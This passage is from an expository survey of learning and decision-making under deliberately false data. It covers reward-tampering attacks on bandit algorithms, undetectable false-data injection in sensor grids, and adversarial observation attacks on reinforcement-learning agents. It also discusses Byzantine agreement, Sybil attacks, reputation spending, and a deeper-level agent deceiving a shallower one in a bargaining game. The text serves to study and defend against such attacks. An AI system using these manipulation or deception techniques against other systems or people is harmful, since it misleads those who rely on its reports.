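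An opponent that can also choose which entries to corrupt needs fewer still. It can change the road in half of the foggy-day entries, or only 5% of the logbook. Researchers call this *nasty noise*, and the best guaranteed error for a deterministic rule is then 2η. The opponent here changes only the road, as random noise does, which answers the reasonable objection that comparing random and malicious noise is unfair because malicious noise can also alter the weather. Random errors in 5% of entries would leave about 95% of the foggy-day entries correct.

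Blanc and colleagues asked how much an opponent gains by choosing which entries to corrupt when the learner has limited computing time. The opponent gains little if the algorithm has to work for any distribution of examples. In that case, if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules despite malicious noise, another can learn it despite nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. But if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the opponent's gain can be arbitrarily large, assuming one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies).

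In the case with a large gap, the algorithm for malicious noise uses contradictions. If the same example appears twice with opposite labels, the opponent must have planted at least one copy, which reveals something about the opponent's behaviour. For algorithms that ignore such pairs, the tolerable noise rates differ by at most a factor of about two.

### Learning by trial and error

False data can do more damage when the learner also decides what to try next. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, such as news articles to show a reader, and sees only the reward for the one it chose. One standard algorithm, ε-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best average reward so far but occasionally chooses one at random. Another, UCB, adds a bonus to each option's average, larger for options it has rarely tried, and chooses the highest total.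 Both cope well with random noise in the rewards.

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker that tries to make an algorithm keep choosing a particular inferior option, the target. The attacker doesn't know the true average rewards, but it sees each choice and reward and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. It does this only when the algorithm tries another option, lowering the reward just enough to put that option's average safely below the target's. The algorithm then seldom tries that option again, so the attacker rarely needs to act. If it raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to change the reward in nearly every round.

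The total size of the changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. The attacker alters only rewards from the better option, so it altered at most six. UCB chose the inferior option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds. One of those two was an opening trial, which the attacker doesn't alter, so a single altered reward seems to have been enough. Random errors in so few rewards would probably have made little difference.

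Jun and colleagues let the attacker change a reward by any amount, which limits their result. If a reward can only be a click or no click, a single lie can't lower an average as far, and they note that this case needs a new analysis. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives another attack on UCB and proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total change to the rewards. It also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

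Defences appeared at about the same time. In 2018, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed a randomized algorithm that tolerates some corruption of the rewards, and Gupta, Koren and Talwar published improved methods in 2019. These methods aim to make losses grow gradually with the total amount of tampering. Jun and colleagues point out that the attacker in Lykouris and coauthors' model has to prepare its changes to every option before the algorithm chooses. This limits the attacker, because one that moved second could concentrate its effort on the one reward the algorithm will see.

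### False readings that agree with each other

Systems that combine many sensors usually check for bad readings. They compute the state that best fits all the readings, then look at the *residuals*, the differences between the actual readings and the ones expected from that state. A large residual suggests a fault. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that in electric power grids, false data pass this test if they fit the model that relates the state to the readings.

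Three sensors measure the same quantity and all read 10, so the best estimate is their average, 10, and the residuals are 0. If a fault adds 5 to one sensor, the estimate rises to 11.67 and the residuals are 3.33, −1.67 and −1.67, which a test on the residuals can detect. If an opponent adds 5 to all three, the estimate rises to 15, an error three times as large, but the test can't detect it because every residual is still 0.

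In general, suppose the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the state, the matrix *H* gives the readings that each state would produce, and *e* is random error. If *x̂* is the least-squares estimate of the state, the residuals are *z* − *Hx̂*. An opponent who adds *Hc* to the readings, for any *c*, moves the estimate to *x̂* + *c*. The residuals become *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which is the same as before. In the example, *c* is 5.

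Random faults could also produce this pattern, but rarely. If each sensor had an independent 1% chance of reading 5 too high, all three would do so together once in a million readings. The opponent needs to know *H* and control enough sensors, and both are hard. But an opponent who controls only two sensors can still defeat a simple repair, such as discarding the sensor with the largest residual. Adding 5 to two sensors gives readings of 15, 15 and 10, so the accurate sensor has the largest residual. Discarding it leaves the operator with two readings that agree on the wrong value.

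### Policies that act on altered observations

The fork's calculations involve one decision at a time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a model for many steps, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds an opponent to an ordinary decision process. When the true state is *s*, the opponent shows the agent a state ν(*s*) from a set *B*(*s*), usually of states close to *s*. The agent acts on what it sees, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. Neither a robust MDP nor an ordinary POMDP allows for an opponent that chooses observations based on the agent's policy.

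For a fixed policy π, the value under the most harmful opponent satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ *R*(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Inside the sum, only the choice of action depends on the false state ŝ. As with the robust equation, repeated updates converge, so a planner can compute how badly a given policy might do.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the opponent can always make the ordinary optimal policy take the wrong action, so that it earns a total reward of zero. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because false observations don't affect how it acts. No deterministic policy in this example does as well as some of the random ones. There may also be no policy that is best in every state, because improving the worst case in one state can require lowering it in another. These results concern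 policies that use only the current observation.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that the opponent can cause, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward for a single step. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is nearly 20,000 times that reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times the reward in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the opponent can shift the probabilities by about 1% or less. In practice, it is useful as motivation for a training method that penalises a policy for acting differently in states that an opponent could make it confuse.

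Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of random and deliberately chosen errors on simulated walking robots they had trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They altered each number in the robots' observations by up to a fixed small amount, either at random or with attacks that use the details of the trained network. The table gives average rewards, with the strongest attack in each case.

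| Robot | No alteration | Random | Chosen | Chosen, after the new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,074 |

Random alterations lowered the reward by 8% for Hopper and 3% for Walker2d, while Humanoid's reward rose slightly, probably by chance. Alterations chosen to do harm, within the same limits, lowered the reward by 77% to 83%. This is probably the clearest comparison in the field, because the robots, limits and scoring are the same. It also shows that testing with random noise is a poor way to measure safety against an opponent. In the video game Pong, chosen changes of at most one brightness level out of 255 per pixel lowered a trained player's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

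The obvious remedy, training under attack, worked badly. A Hopper trained with attacks on half of its steps scored only 174 when it was not under attack. The new method did much better, though the first two robots still lost about half or more of their reward.

These measurements understate what an opponent could do, because each attack is only the best that someone had thought of. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) noticed that if the agent's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary decision problem in which its reward is the agent's loss. The opponent can therefore learn an attack by trial and error, without looking inside the agent's network. On two simulated robots, the learned opponent made the robot run the wrong way, whereas an earlier strong attack had made it stop moving.

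Neural networks are only partly responsible for the weakness. The 2021 paper also includes an agent on a small grid whose policy is computed exactly, without a network. An opponent that shifts the agent's apparent position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap. Memory helps, because a fixed opponent turns the agent's task into a POMDP. But the opponent may change, so the paper's training method alternates between improving the agent and improving the opponent.

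The most harmful opponent may leave some observations alone, as the tow-truck owner does by being honest on small trips. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid where the best and worst routes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attack that pushed the agent off its preferred action at every step, including in that cell, would keep it away from the worst outcome. The paper's attack first searches for the lowest-reward routes, then alters observations so that the agent follows them.

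With several agents, one agent's false observation can hurt the others. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, He, Han and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that receives a false position for another agent, plans a straight path past it, and crashes into it. In their model, each agent has its own opponent, which gains whatever that agent loses. The agents may have different goals, so there is no single worst case to plan for. He, Han and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium among all the agents and opponents, which they call a *robust equilibrium*, and prove that one exists under certain conditions.

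An opponent can also do great damage with a single change made in advance. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) studies a robot that crosses a five-by-five grid to reach the far corner. The robot navigates by signals from seven sensors, and one move in five goes astray at random. Without an opponent, these slips take it into a hazardous cell in the middle of the grid 8.5% of the time. An opponent who knows the robot's control rules can raise this to 72% by replacing one sensor's signal with another's before the robot sets out. Two replacements raise it to 86.1%, and further ones add almost nothing.

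Finding the best replacements is NP-hard, but a standard solver found them on grids of up to 45 by 45 cells. Rahmani and colleagues did not test random replacements, some of which would have been harmless. For example, replacing the second sensor's signal with the first's would have had no effect, because the robot responds to both by moving east.

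## Cross-checking sources when some may lie

Checking several sources can protect someone whom a single source could fool, even if nobody knows which sources lie or why, but only if the number of liars is limited. Much of the theory comes from computer science, where researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way at all, including telling different lies to different participants. They study what the honest participants can still achieve when at most *m* of the *n* participants are Byzantine.

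### Agreement with a liar in the group

Suppose a scout looks at the fork and radios two drivers, Ana and Ben, who each carry half of a machine. The drivers can also radio each other. They need a procedure that meets two requirements:

1. All honest drivers take the same road.
2. If the scout is honest, every honest driver takes the road the scout names.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts this task as a general sending orders to lieutenants, and shows that no procedure works for three participants if one of them may lie.

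Suppose the scout tells Ana to go left, and Ben tells her that the scout told him to go right. If the scout is honest and Ben is lying, Ana must go left to meet requirement 2. If instead the scout is lying and Ben is honest, Ana receives the same messages, so she must still go left. By the same reasoning, Ben must go right, because the scout told him "right" and, for all he knows, Ana is the liar. A lying scout can therefore send two honest drivers down different roads.

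Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, prove that the task remains impossible however many rounds of messages the participants exchange. They also prove that coping with *m* liars requires at least 3*m* + 1 participants. If 3*m* were enough, three people could each play the parts of *m* participants and so cope with one liar, which the first result rules out.

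With a third driver, the group can tolerate one liar. The scout radios all three drivers, each driver tells the other two what the scout said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one driver lies, each of the others still has two true versions, one from the scout and one from the other honest driver. If the scout lies, all three drivers are honest, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same choice. For example, if the scout tells two drivers "left" and one "right", all three go left.

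To tolerate more than one liar, the drivers also have to pass on what they heard about what others heard, which takes *m* + 1 rounds for *m* liars. With the method of Lamport and colleagues, the number of messages needed for one order grows from 9 for four participants with one liar to 156 for seven with two and 3,609 for ten with three.

Settling for rough agreement doesn't lower the threshold. Suppose three people could agree on a departure time to within ten minutes despite one liar. The scout could then name 1:00 to mean "left" and 2:00 to mean "right". A driver whose time came out at 1:10 or earlier would go left, and one whose time came out at 1:50 or later would go right. Anyone in between would copy the other driver, or go right if the other was also undecided. Two honest drivers would then always take the same road, which no method can guarantee when one of three participants may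 lie.

Agreement also doesn't make a report true. A scout who tells every driver the same lie sends them all down the blocked road. To guard against this, the drivers need several scouts. They can run the procedure once for each scout, so that they all hold the same list of reports, and then apply the same rule to it, such as following the majority.

Even then, honest scouts make mistakes, and liars can exploit those mistakes. If nine scouts are each independently right 80% of the time, the traveller's expected payoff is about 0.96. It falls to 0.89 if two of them answer at random, and to 0.70 if those two know the truth and always lie, because the majority is then right only if at least five of the seven honest scouts are.

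### Signatures, crashes and delays

The argument about Ana and Ben relies on each being able to misquote the scout. A digital signature prevents this because it is a code attached to a message that anyone can check but only the sender can produce. If the scout is honest, Ben can't show Ana a signed order to go right. If the scout signs contradictory orders, Ana and Ben can exchange them, see that the scout is lying, and both follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as staying put. With signed messages, three participants can tolerate one liar, and Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement is possible with any number of liars.

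Signatures don't remove the need for an honest majority when participants vote on a fact. That is probably why Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper gives 2*m* + 1 as the number of computers needed to tolerate *m* faulty ones with signatures, even though agreement alone has no such minimum.

The original work was about faulty computers. Its thresholds also hold for dishonest participants, but the signatures needed are different. Pease and colleagues point out that if faults are random, any code that scrambles the data suitably is enough, since a broken machine would produce a valid code only by luck. An intelligent liar might work out how to forge such a code, so stopping one takes real cryptography. Lamport complains in his note that most engineers missed this distinction. They rejected signatures as too expensive and built systems with 3*m* + 1 computers where 2*m* + 1 would have been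 enough.

Participants that merely crash are easier to handle, because they stop sending messages but never send false ones. How much easier depends on how long messages can take to arrive. If every message arrives within a known time, a participant whose message hasn't arrived by then must have crashed. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied a harder case in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, where the limit on delays is unknown or holds only after some unknown time. The table gives the number of participants needed to reach agreement when *m* of them are faulty.

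| What faulty participants may do | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only later |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sending | no minimum | 2*m* + 1 |
| Lie, with signatures | no minimum | 3*m* + 1 |
| Lie, without signatures | 3*m* + 1 | 3*m* + 1 |

Signatures lose their advantage in the right-hand column because nobody can wait for everyone. If *m* participants may never answer, a driver has to act after hearing from *n* − *m*. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*m* members. If faulty participants only crash, one shared member is enough to stop the two groups from reaching different decisions, so *n* has to be more than 2*m*. But a shared member who lies can sign "left" for one group and "right" for the other, and both groups may act before they compare the messages they received. At least one shared member therefore has to be honest, so *n* − 2*m* has to be more than *m*,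 which means *n* has to be more than 3*m*.

### Medians and trimmed means

When the reports are numbers, some ways of combining them limit the influence of any one source. Suppose the traveller asks five people how many hours the road crew will need to clear the landslide, and they answer 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100. The mean is 28, but the median, or middle value, is 10. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, which gives about 10.3.

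One liar can move the mean to any value. To make it 50, the person who said 100 only has to say 210. The median and the trimmed mean don't allow this. If at most *m* sources lie and the traveller drops the *m* highest and *m* lowest reports, every remaining report is within the range of the honest ones. For a false report to remain above that range, the *m* reports dropped from the top would have to be false too, making *m* + 1 liars. The median also stays within that range as long as fewer than half of the sources lie.

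A liar can still move the result within the range of the honest reports. If the fifth person had said 11 instead of 100, the trimmed mean would still have been 10.3, and nobody would have had a reason to suspect them. By saying 9 or less, they could have lowered it to 9.7. The difference is small because the honest reports are close together. If the four honest people had said 4, 8, 12 and 16, the liar could have put both the trimmed mean and the median anywhere from 8 to 12. If a traveller takes the detour whenever the estimate is above 11 hours, the liar could then decide which route the traveller takes.

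Collecting more reports reduces random error, but not the bias from lying sources if the share of liars stays the same. Suppose the honest reports follow a normal distribution around the truth with a standard deviation of 3 hours, and one source in five always reports a very high figure. In a large group, the median of all the reports is then about one hour too high, because it falls at the value that 62.5% of the honest reports are below.

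When everyone is honest and errors are normally distributed, a median needs about 1.57 times as many reports as a mean to be equally precise. Dropping extreme reports can also remove the most important one, since the person who said 100 hours may be the only one who has seen a second landslide further up the road.

### Averaging between neighbours

In a large network, no one may be able to collect all the reports. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a method in which each participant uses only local information. To guard against *F* liars, each participant looks at its neighbours' values at every step and drops up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below it. It then averages the rest with its own value. With enough connections, the honest participants' values converge.

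A network with many paths through it can still fail to reach agreement. Suppose eight drivers form two groups of four. Each can talk to everyone in their own group and to one person in the other, and *F* is 1. One group thinks the crew needs 10 hours, and the other thinks it needs 20. Each driver hears only one value that differs from their own, and drops it. The groups therefore never move towards each other, even though nobody is lying and at least four drivers would have to be lost to cut the network in two. If each driver had two contacts in the other group, one outside value would survive the trimming. With equal weights, the groups would move to 12 and 18 after one step.

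A condition called (*r*, *s*)-robustness rules out such deadlocks. The slides *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* define it roughly as requiring that, for any two separate groups in the network, at least *s* of their members have at least *r* neighbours outside their own group. To withstand *F* liars, *r* should be at least *F* + 1 because trimming may remove *F* outside values, and *s* should be at least *F* + 1 because *F* of the members with outside contacts may be liars.

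These arguments are easy to get wrong. Lamport and colleagues wrote that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. Forty years later, *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) described a computer-checked proof for the trimming method above. The check showed that the main theorem had been stated imprecisely and that the original proof had several gaps.

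### Messages between trained agents

Agents trained with reinforcement learning to work together often also learn to exchange messages. These messages may be lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so it is unclear what their median would represent. Researchers have tried repairing suspicious messages, voting on actions instead of messages, and giving doubtful messages less weight.

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to take over one agent's messages and reduce the team's reward. In one of their games, three predators hunt six prey on a small grid, and at least two predators have to pounce together to catch one. At the start of training, when the attacker was only adding random noise, the team's performance hardly changed. By the end, the team's reward had fallen by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another.

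One defence is a filter with a detector that estimates the probability that each message needs repair and a second network that tries to reconstruct the original. The filter brought the team's reward almost back to normal. In a traffic game, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%.

Xue and colleagues then kept the filter fixed and let the attacker train against it. The predators' reward fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions of the hunt. A filter fitted to one attacker's habits became less reliable when the attacker adapted, much as an error rate does when it was measured before the opponent adapted. Training a mixture of filters against a growing collection of attackers raised the average reward modestly, from 31.9 to 35.4 in the harder version and from 40.7 to 41.8 in the easier one. Xue and colleagues also assumed that malicious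 agents don't cooperate with each other.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. During training, the agent learns to act on a random subset of *k* of the messages it receives. Once deployed, it computes an action for every subset of that size. If the actions are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median. As long as more than half of the subsets contain no malicious message, the median lies within the range of actions computed from those clean subsets.

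With ten agents, each receives nine messages. Suppose two of the nine are malicious. There are C(9, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the nine messages, and C(7, *k*) of these subsets contain no malicious messages.

| Messages in each subset | All subsets | Clean subsets | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

The guarantee therefore holds for subsets of one or two messages but not three. With three malicious messages, only 15 of the 36 pairs are clean, so the agent has to consider messages one at a time and can't combine information from them. Protecting against more malicious messages limits what the agents can learn from each other.

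If the agent has to choose between separate actions, such as left and right, it takes a vote instead, and it may not be enough for most subsets to be clean. With pairs, 15 of the 36 contain a malicious message, so an action needs at least 16 votes to be certain of support from a clean pair. If the 21 clean pairs split evenly between three actions, each gets only 7 votes, and the pairs with malicious messages could make a fourth action win. The agent can check the vote count at every step, but it can't ensure that honest messages agree.

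Sun and colleagues' 2022 tests used pairs of messages in a food-gathering game and a simulated stock-management task. Agents without a defence, and agents trained under attack, sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. With voting, one or two attackers made little difference to the reward. Voting still did better than the alternatives against three attackers, although its guarantee no longer applied.

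Voting works poorly when only one agent knows something. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, tested voting on tasks such as finding food that only another agent had seen. It performed badly even without an attack, because a consensus leaves out what a single sender knows.

An alternative is to compare each message with what the receiver already knows. An agent that has searched a location and found nothing should doubt a message placing the target there. The agent scores each action using its own observations. It then multiplies each message's contribution, which can be positive or negative, by a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the scores. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its total score.

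Suppose the agent's own observations give "left" a score of 1 and "right" a score of 0, and a false message adds 3 to "right". If the agent gives the message full weight, its probability of going left falls from 73% to 12%. With a weight of 0.1, the probability falls only to 67%.

Weighting gave the best overall results in three tasks under four kinds of attack. But the attacker could alter only randomly chosen messages, so the tests didn't include an opponent that saves its lies for when they matter most. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information. This is a serious limitation, since agents communicate mainly to learn things they can't observe.

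More recently, *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) returns to the generals problem, considering tasks that need only some of the agents, such as a hunt that requires three predators out of five. Either at least three should join in or none should. A single round of voting is risky. If three honest agents are willing and the rule is to go on four "yes" votes, a malicious agent can send its "yes" to only one of them. That agent counts four votes and goes alone.

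Their protocol repeats the vote for a random number of rounds, which the agents don't learn until the last one. In the earlier rounds, an agent stays in only if it counts at least four "yes" votes, one more than the task needs. If a malicious agent splits the group in one of these rounds, too few willing agents remain and everyone gives up in the next round. To cause harm, the malicious agent has to guess which round will be the last. If the number of rounds were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, it would succeed at most 5% of the time. Mao and colleagues report that their protocol can work when up to half of the agents are malicious, compared with a third for full agreement. But it needs a shared source of random numbers that the attacker can't predict.

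### When many reports come from one source

All these methods rely on a limit to the number of false reports, and that limit is easy to set too low. Suppose two of the honest people who estimated the crew's work repeat the liar's figure of 100 hours without checking for themselves. One liar now accounts for three of the five reports, which are 9, 10, 100, 100 and 100. The median is 100 and the trimmed mean is 70.

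The guarantees in Lamport and colleagues' model hold even if the traitors collude and forge each other's signatures, as long as there are at most *m* of them. But *m* may be too low if it is chosen as if sources became dishonest independently. If each of five sources independently has a 10% chance of being a liar, the chance that at least three are liars is below 1%. If all five work for the tow-truck owner, and there is a 10% chance that he has told them to lie, the chance that at least three are liars is 10%.

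The owner can also pose as several people. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, but an owner with seven radios could call in as seven witnesses and outvote six honest ones. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent it if anyone can create a new one, because two signatures may belong to the same person. The traveller would have to count something harder to multiply, such as drivers who turn up in person.

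If only one scout has seen the road, the median of the reports is that scout's report, and no voting rule can improve on it. The traveller then has to consider how reliable the scout has been and what the scout could gain by lying.

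## Judging a source by its record and its aims

When only one scout has seen the road, the traveller has no other reports to compare but can look back at what this scout said on earlier trips. The simplest way to use such a record is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online commerce based on this idea. A source with *r* true reports and *s* false ones scores

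(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

A scout with eight true reports and two false ones therefore scores 9/12, or 0.75. The extra numbers count as one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one, so a newcomer starts at 1/2 and rises only to 2/3 after one true report. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes what the traveller should believe about the scout's accuracy if every level of accuracy seemed equally likely at first.

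The score doesn't show how long the record is. A scout with 89 true and 29 false reports also scores 0.75, but the standard deviation of the traveller's belief is then about 0.04, compared with 0.12 after ten reports. A long record can also be out of date. If a scout gives 100 true reports and then ten false ones, the score is still 0.90. Some systems therefore give old reports less weight, for example by multiplying all earlier counts by 0.9 whenever a new report comes in. The same scout would then score 0.37. But this also helps liars, since a lie from ten reports ago counts for only about a third as much as a new one.

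### Discounting advisers or reinterpreting them

A traveller with no record of a guide can ask other drivers about him, but they may lie too. In *Coping with inaccurate reputation sources*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues assume that agents may give false accounts of others when it benefits them. Their model, described in *TRAVOS* (2006), compares an adviser's past opinions with what happened when the agent dealt with the same parties itself. The less accurate those opinions were, the less weight the model gives the adviser's next one. BLADE, which Kevin Regan, Pascal Poupart and Robin Cohen published the same year, instead learns how each adviser's opinions relate to the truth and translates them accordingly.

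The difference matters most for an adviser who is nearly always wrong. Suppose a driver has given opinions on 20 guides whom the traveller later hired. Of the ten she called reliable, one was. Of the ten she called unreliable, nine were reliable. She was right about two guides in 20, so a system that discounts bad advisers will almost ignore her. A system that reinterprets her opinions can apply the beta rule to each kind separately. When she calls a guide unreliable, the chance that he is reliable is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, and when she calls him reliable, it is 0.17. The record of a driver who had been right about 18 of the 20 would give the same two figures, with the labels swapped.

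When a question has only two possible answers, a source that always lies can be as informative as one that never does. With more possible answers, the lies are less informative. If just one of three roads is open and a liar names a blocked one, the traveller still has two to choose from. An adviser is useless when their answers have no connection with the truth, as with a driver who praises everyone.

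Reinterpretation also makes it possible to use reports from honest advisers with unusual standards, such as a driver who calls a guide unreliable for being five minutes late. It is especially useful when most advisers are biased, because discounting would then discard nearly all the available information. But it relies on each adviser keeping the same habits, so it fails against an opponent who starts telling the truth once the traveller reverses his reports. Discounting wastes information from a predictable liar, but it leaves the traveller less exposed to one who adapts.

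### Spending a good reputation

The tow-truck owner can also use the reputation score to work out how many true reports he must give before the traveller will act on a lie. Suppose the traveller follows any source that scores at least 0.8 and otherwise takes the detour. The score is at least 0.8 when *r* is at least 4*s* + 3, so the owner needs three true reports before his first lie and four more before each later one.

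Now suppose the owner tells the truth on trips with a stake of 1, and lies on a trip with a stake of 10 as soon as his score reaches 0.8. The traveller checks every report afterwards but takes the detour whenever the score is below 0.8, so he follows only the lies. In each later round of five trips, the traveller earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from detours and loses 10 by following the lie, while the owner's record settles at about 80% true.

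The traveller can weight each report by how much is at stake. If a large lie counts ten times as much as a small truth, then after three small truths and one large lie the owner's score would be (3 + 1)/(3 + 10 + 2), or 0.27. He would need 40 more small truths to regain the traveller's trust, which makes a second large lie harder, but weighting doesn't prevent the first.

The owner can also avoid those 40 reports by calling in under a new name, since a newcomer starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after three small true reports. To remove this advantage, the traveller could treat every newcomer as if he had already told a lie at a stake of 10. Changing names would then gain the owner nothing, but every honest newcomer would have to give 43 small true reports before anyone listened, unless he could leave a deposit that he would lose if he lied. Systems that record only good conduct have a similar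 problem, because a known liar and a newcomer look the same in them.

### Deciding whether to ask

Asking other agents for information takes time, and their answers may be false. Chen (2020), in *Coping with uncertainties in agent cooperation*, objects that existing trust systems aim for accurate scores without considering the resources and time needed to compute them. Chen proposes using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to decide when an agent should query its neighbours about uncertain parts of the state, allowing for the possibility that those neighbours are malicious.

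A small version of the fork example shows why planning ahead helps. The traveller now doesn't know which road the landslide blocks or whether the neighbour always tells the truth or always lies, and both kinds of neighbour are equally likely. For a single trip, the neighbour's report is worthless, and the traveller should take the detour for a payoff of 0.3. With two trips, he can take the detour on the first day, ask the neighbour as well, and find out that evening whether the answer was true. On the second day he asks again and follows the report if the first answer was true, or reverses it if the first was false, for a guaranteed payoff of 1. The total is 1.3, compared with 0.6 for two detours, so asking both questions is worthwhile if it lowers the total by less than 0.7.

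This plan fails if the neighbour knows the traveller is testing him. A hostile neighbour tells the truth on the first day and lies on the second, when the traveller trusts him. The second trip is then worth 0 on average, and the total falls to 0.3, which is worse than never asking.

Chen also provides an algorithm that relearns the model when malicious agents change their behaviour, and reports that it balanced decision quality against response time and withstood sophisticated attacks. Relearning should help against a source that keeps lying after it changes, but it can't protect against a single large lie, because the record shows no change until the damage is done. To anticipate such a lie, the traveller has to consider what the neighbour wants and what the neighbour expects him to do.

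### Beliefs about beliefs

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published a model for such questions, the *interactive POMDP*. It extends the agent's belief from the state *s*, as in an ordinary POMDP, to pairs (*s*, θ), where θ is the other agent's *type*. A type consists of the other agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent, and its fixed characteristics, such as its payoffs and what it can observe.

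Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write out the belief update. Leaving out the agent's own action, the new belief after the other agent takes action *a* is proportional to

Σ₍s, θ₎ Pr(*a* | s, θ) × Pr(s′ | s, *a*) × Pr(θ′ | θ, s, *a*) × b(s, θ)

The first factor gives more weight to types that would probably have acted this way. The second predicts how the state has changed, and the third how the other agent's beliefs have changed. To calculate the first factor, the agent has to solve the other agent's decision problem from the other agent's point of view. If the other agent is also modelling this agent, its decision problem contains another decision problem, and so on without end.

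In practice, modellers cut the chain off at some depth. At level −1, an agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. A level-0 agent assumes that others are at level −1, a level-1 agent assumes that they are at level 0, and so on. At the fork, the chain runs like this:

| Level | Agent | What the agent thinks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Traveller | The source has a fixed habit of telling the truth | Follows the report |
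| 1 | Owner | The traveller follows reports | Lies |
| 2 | Traveller | The owner thinks I follow reports | Does the opposite |
| 3 | Owner | The traveller does the opposite | Tells the truth |

Each agent beats the one directly above it in the table, but greater depth helps only if it matches the opponent. The level-2 traveller reverses every report, so he loses to a level-3 owner and would also lose to an honest guide.

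A level-*k* agent can't solve this by modelling opponents at its own level or deeper. It would need to model an opponent that already has a complete model of the agent, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference. Whatever level a designer chooses, the agent can't model a deeper opponent.

### How a deeper agent exploits a shallower one

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, a later version of their work, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) show what a deeper opponent can do and propose a defence. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph.) Their main test is a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

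The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish and want to keep as much as possible, and never less than a minimum, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from a selfish sender to push them up, but accept anything from a random one, since refusing wouldn't affect later offers.

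A level-1 sender can work this out. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, including a long run of low ones, so no offer can rule that type out. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the receiver's list, which doesn't include the sender's true type. The sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its minimum.

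### An alarm for behaviour that doesn't fit

The receiver can notice that something is wrong even though it can't understand the trick. Alon and colleagues compare its position to that of an ant colony infiltrated by a parasite that looks like an ant but eats instead of working. In every round, their defence runs two tests for each type of sender on the receiver's list.

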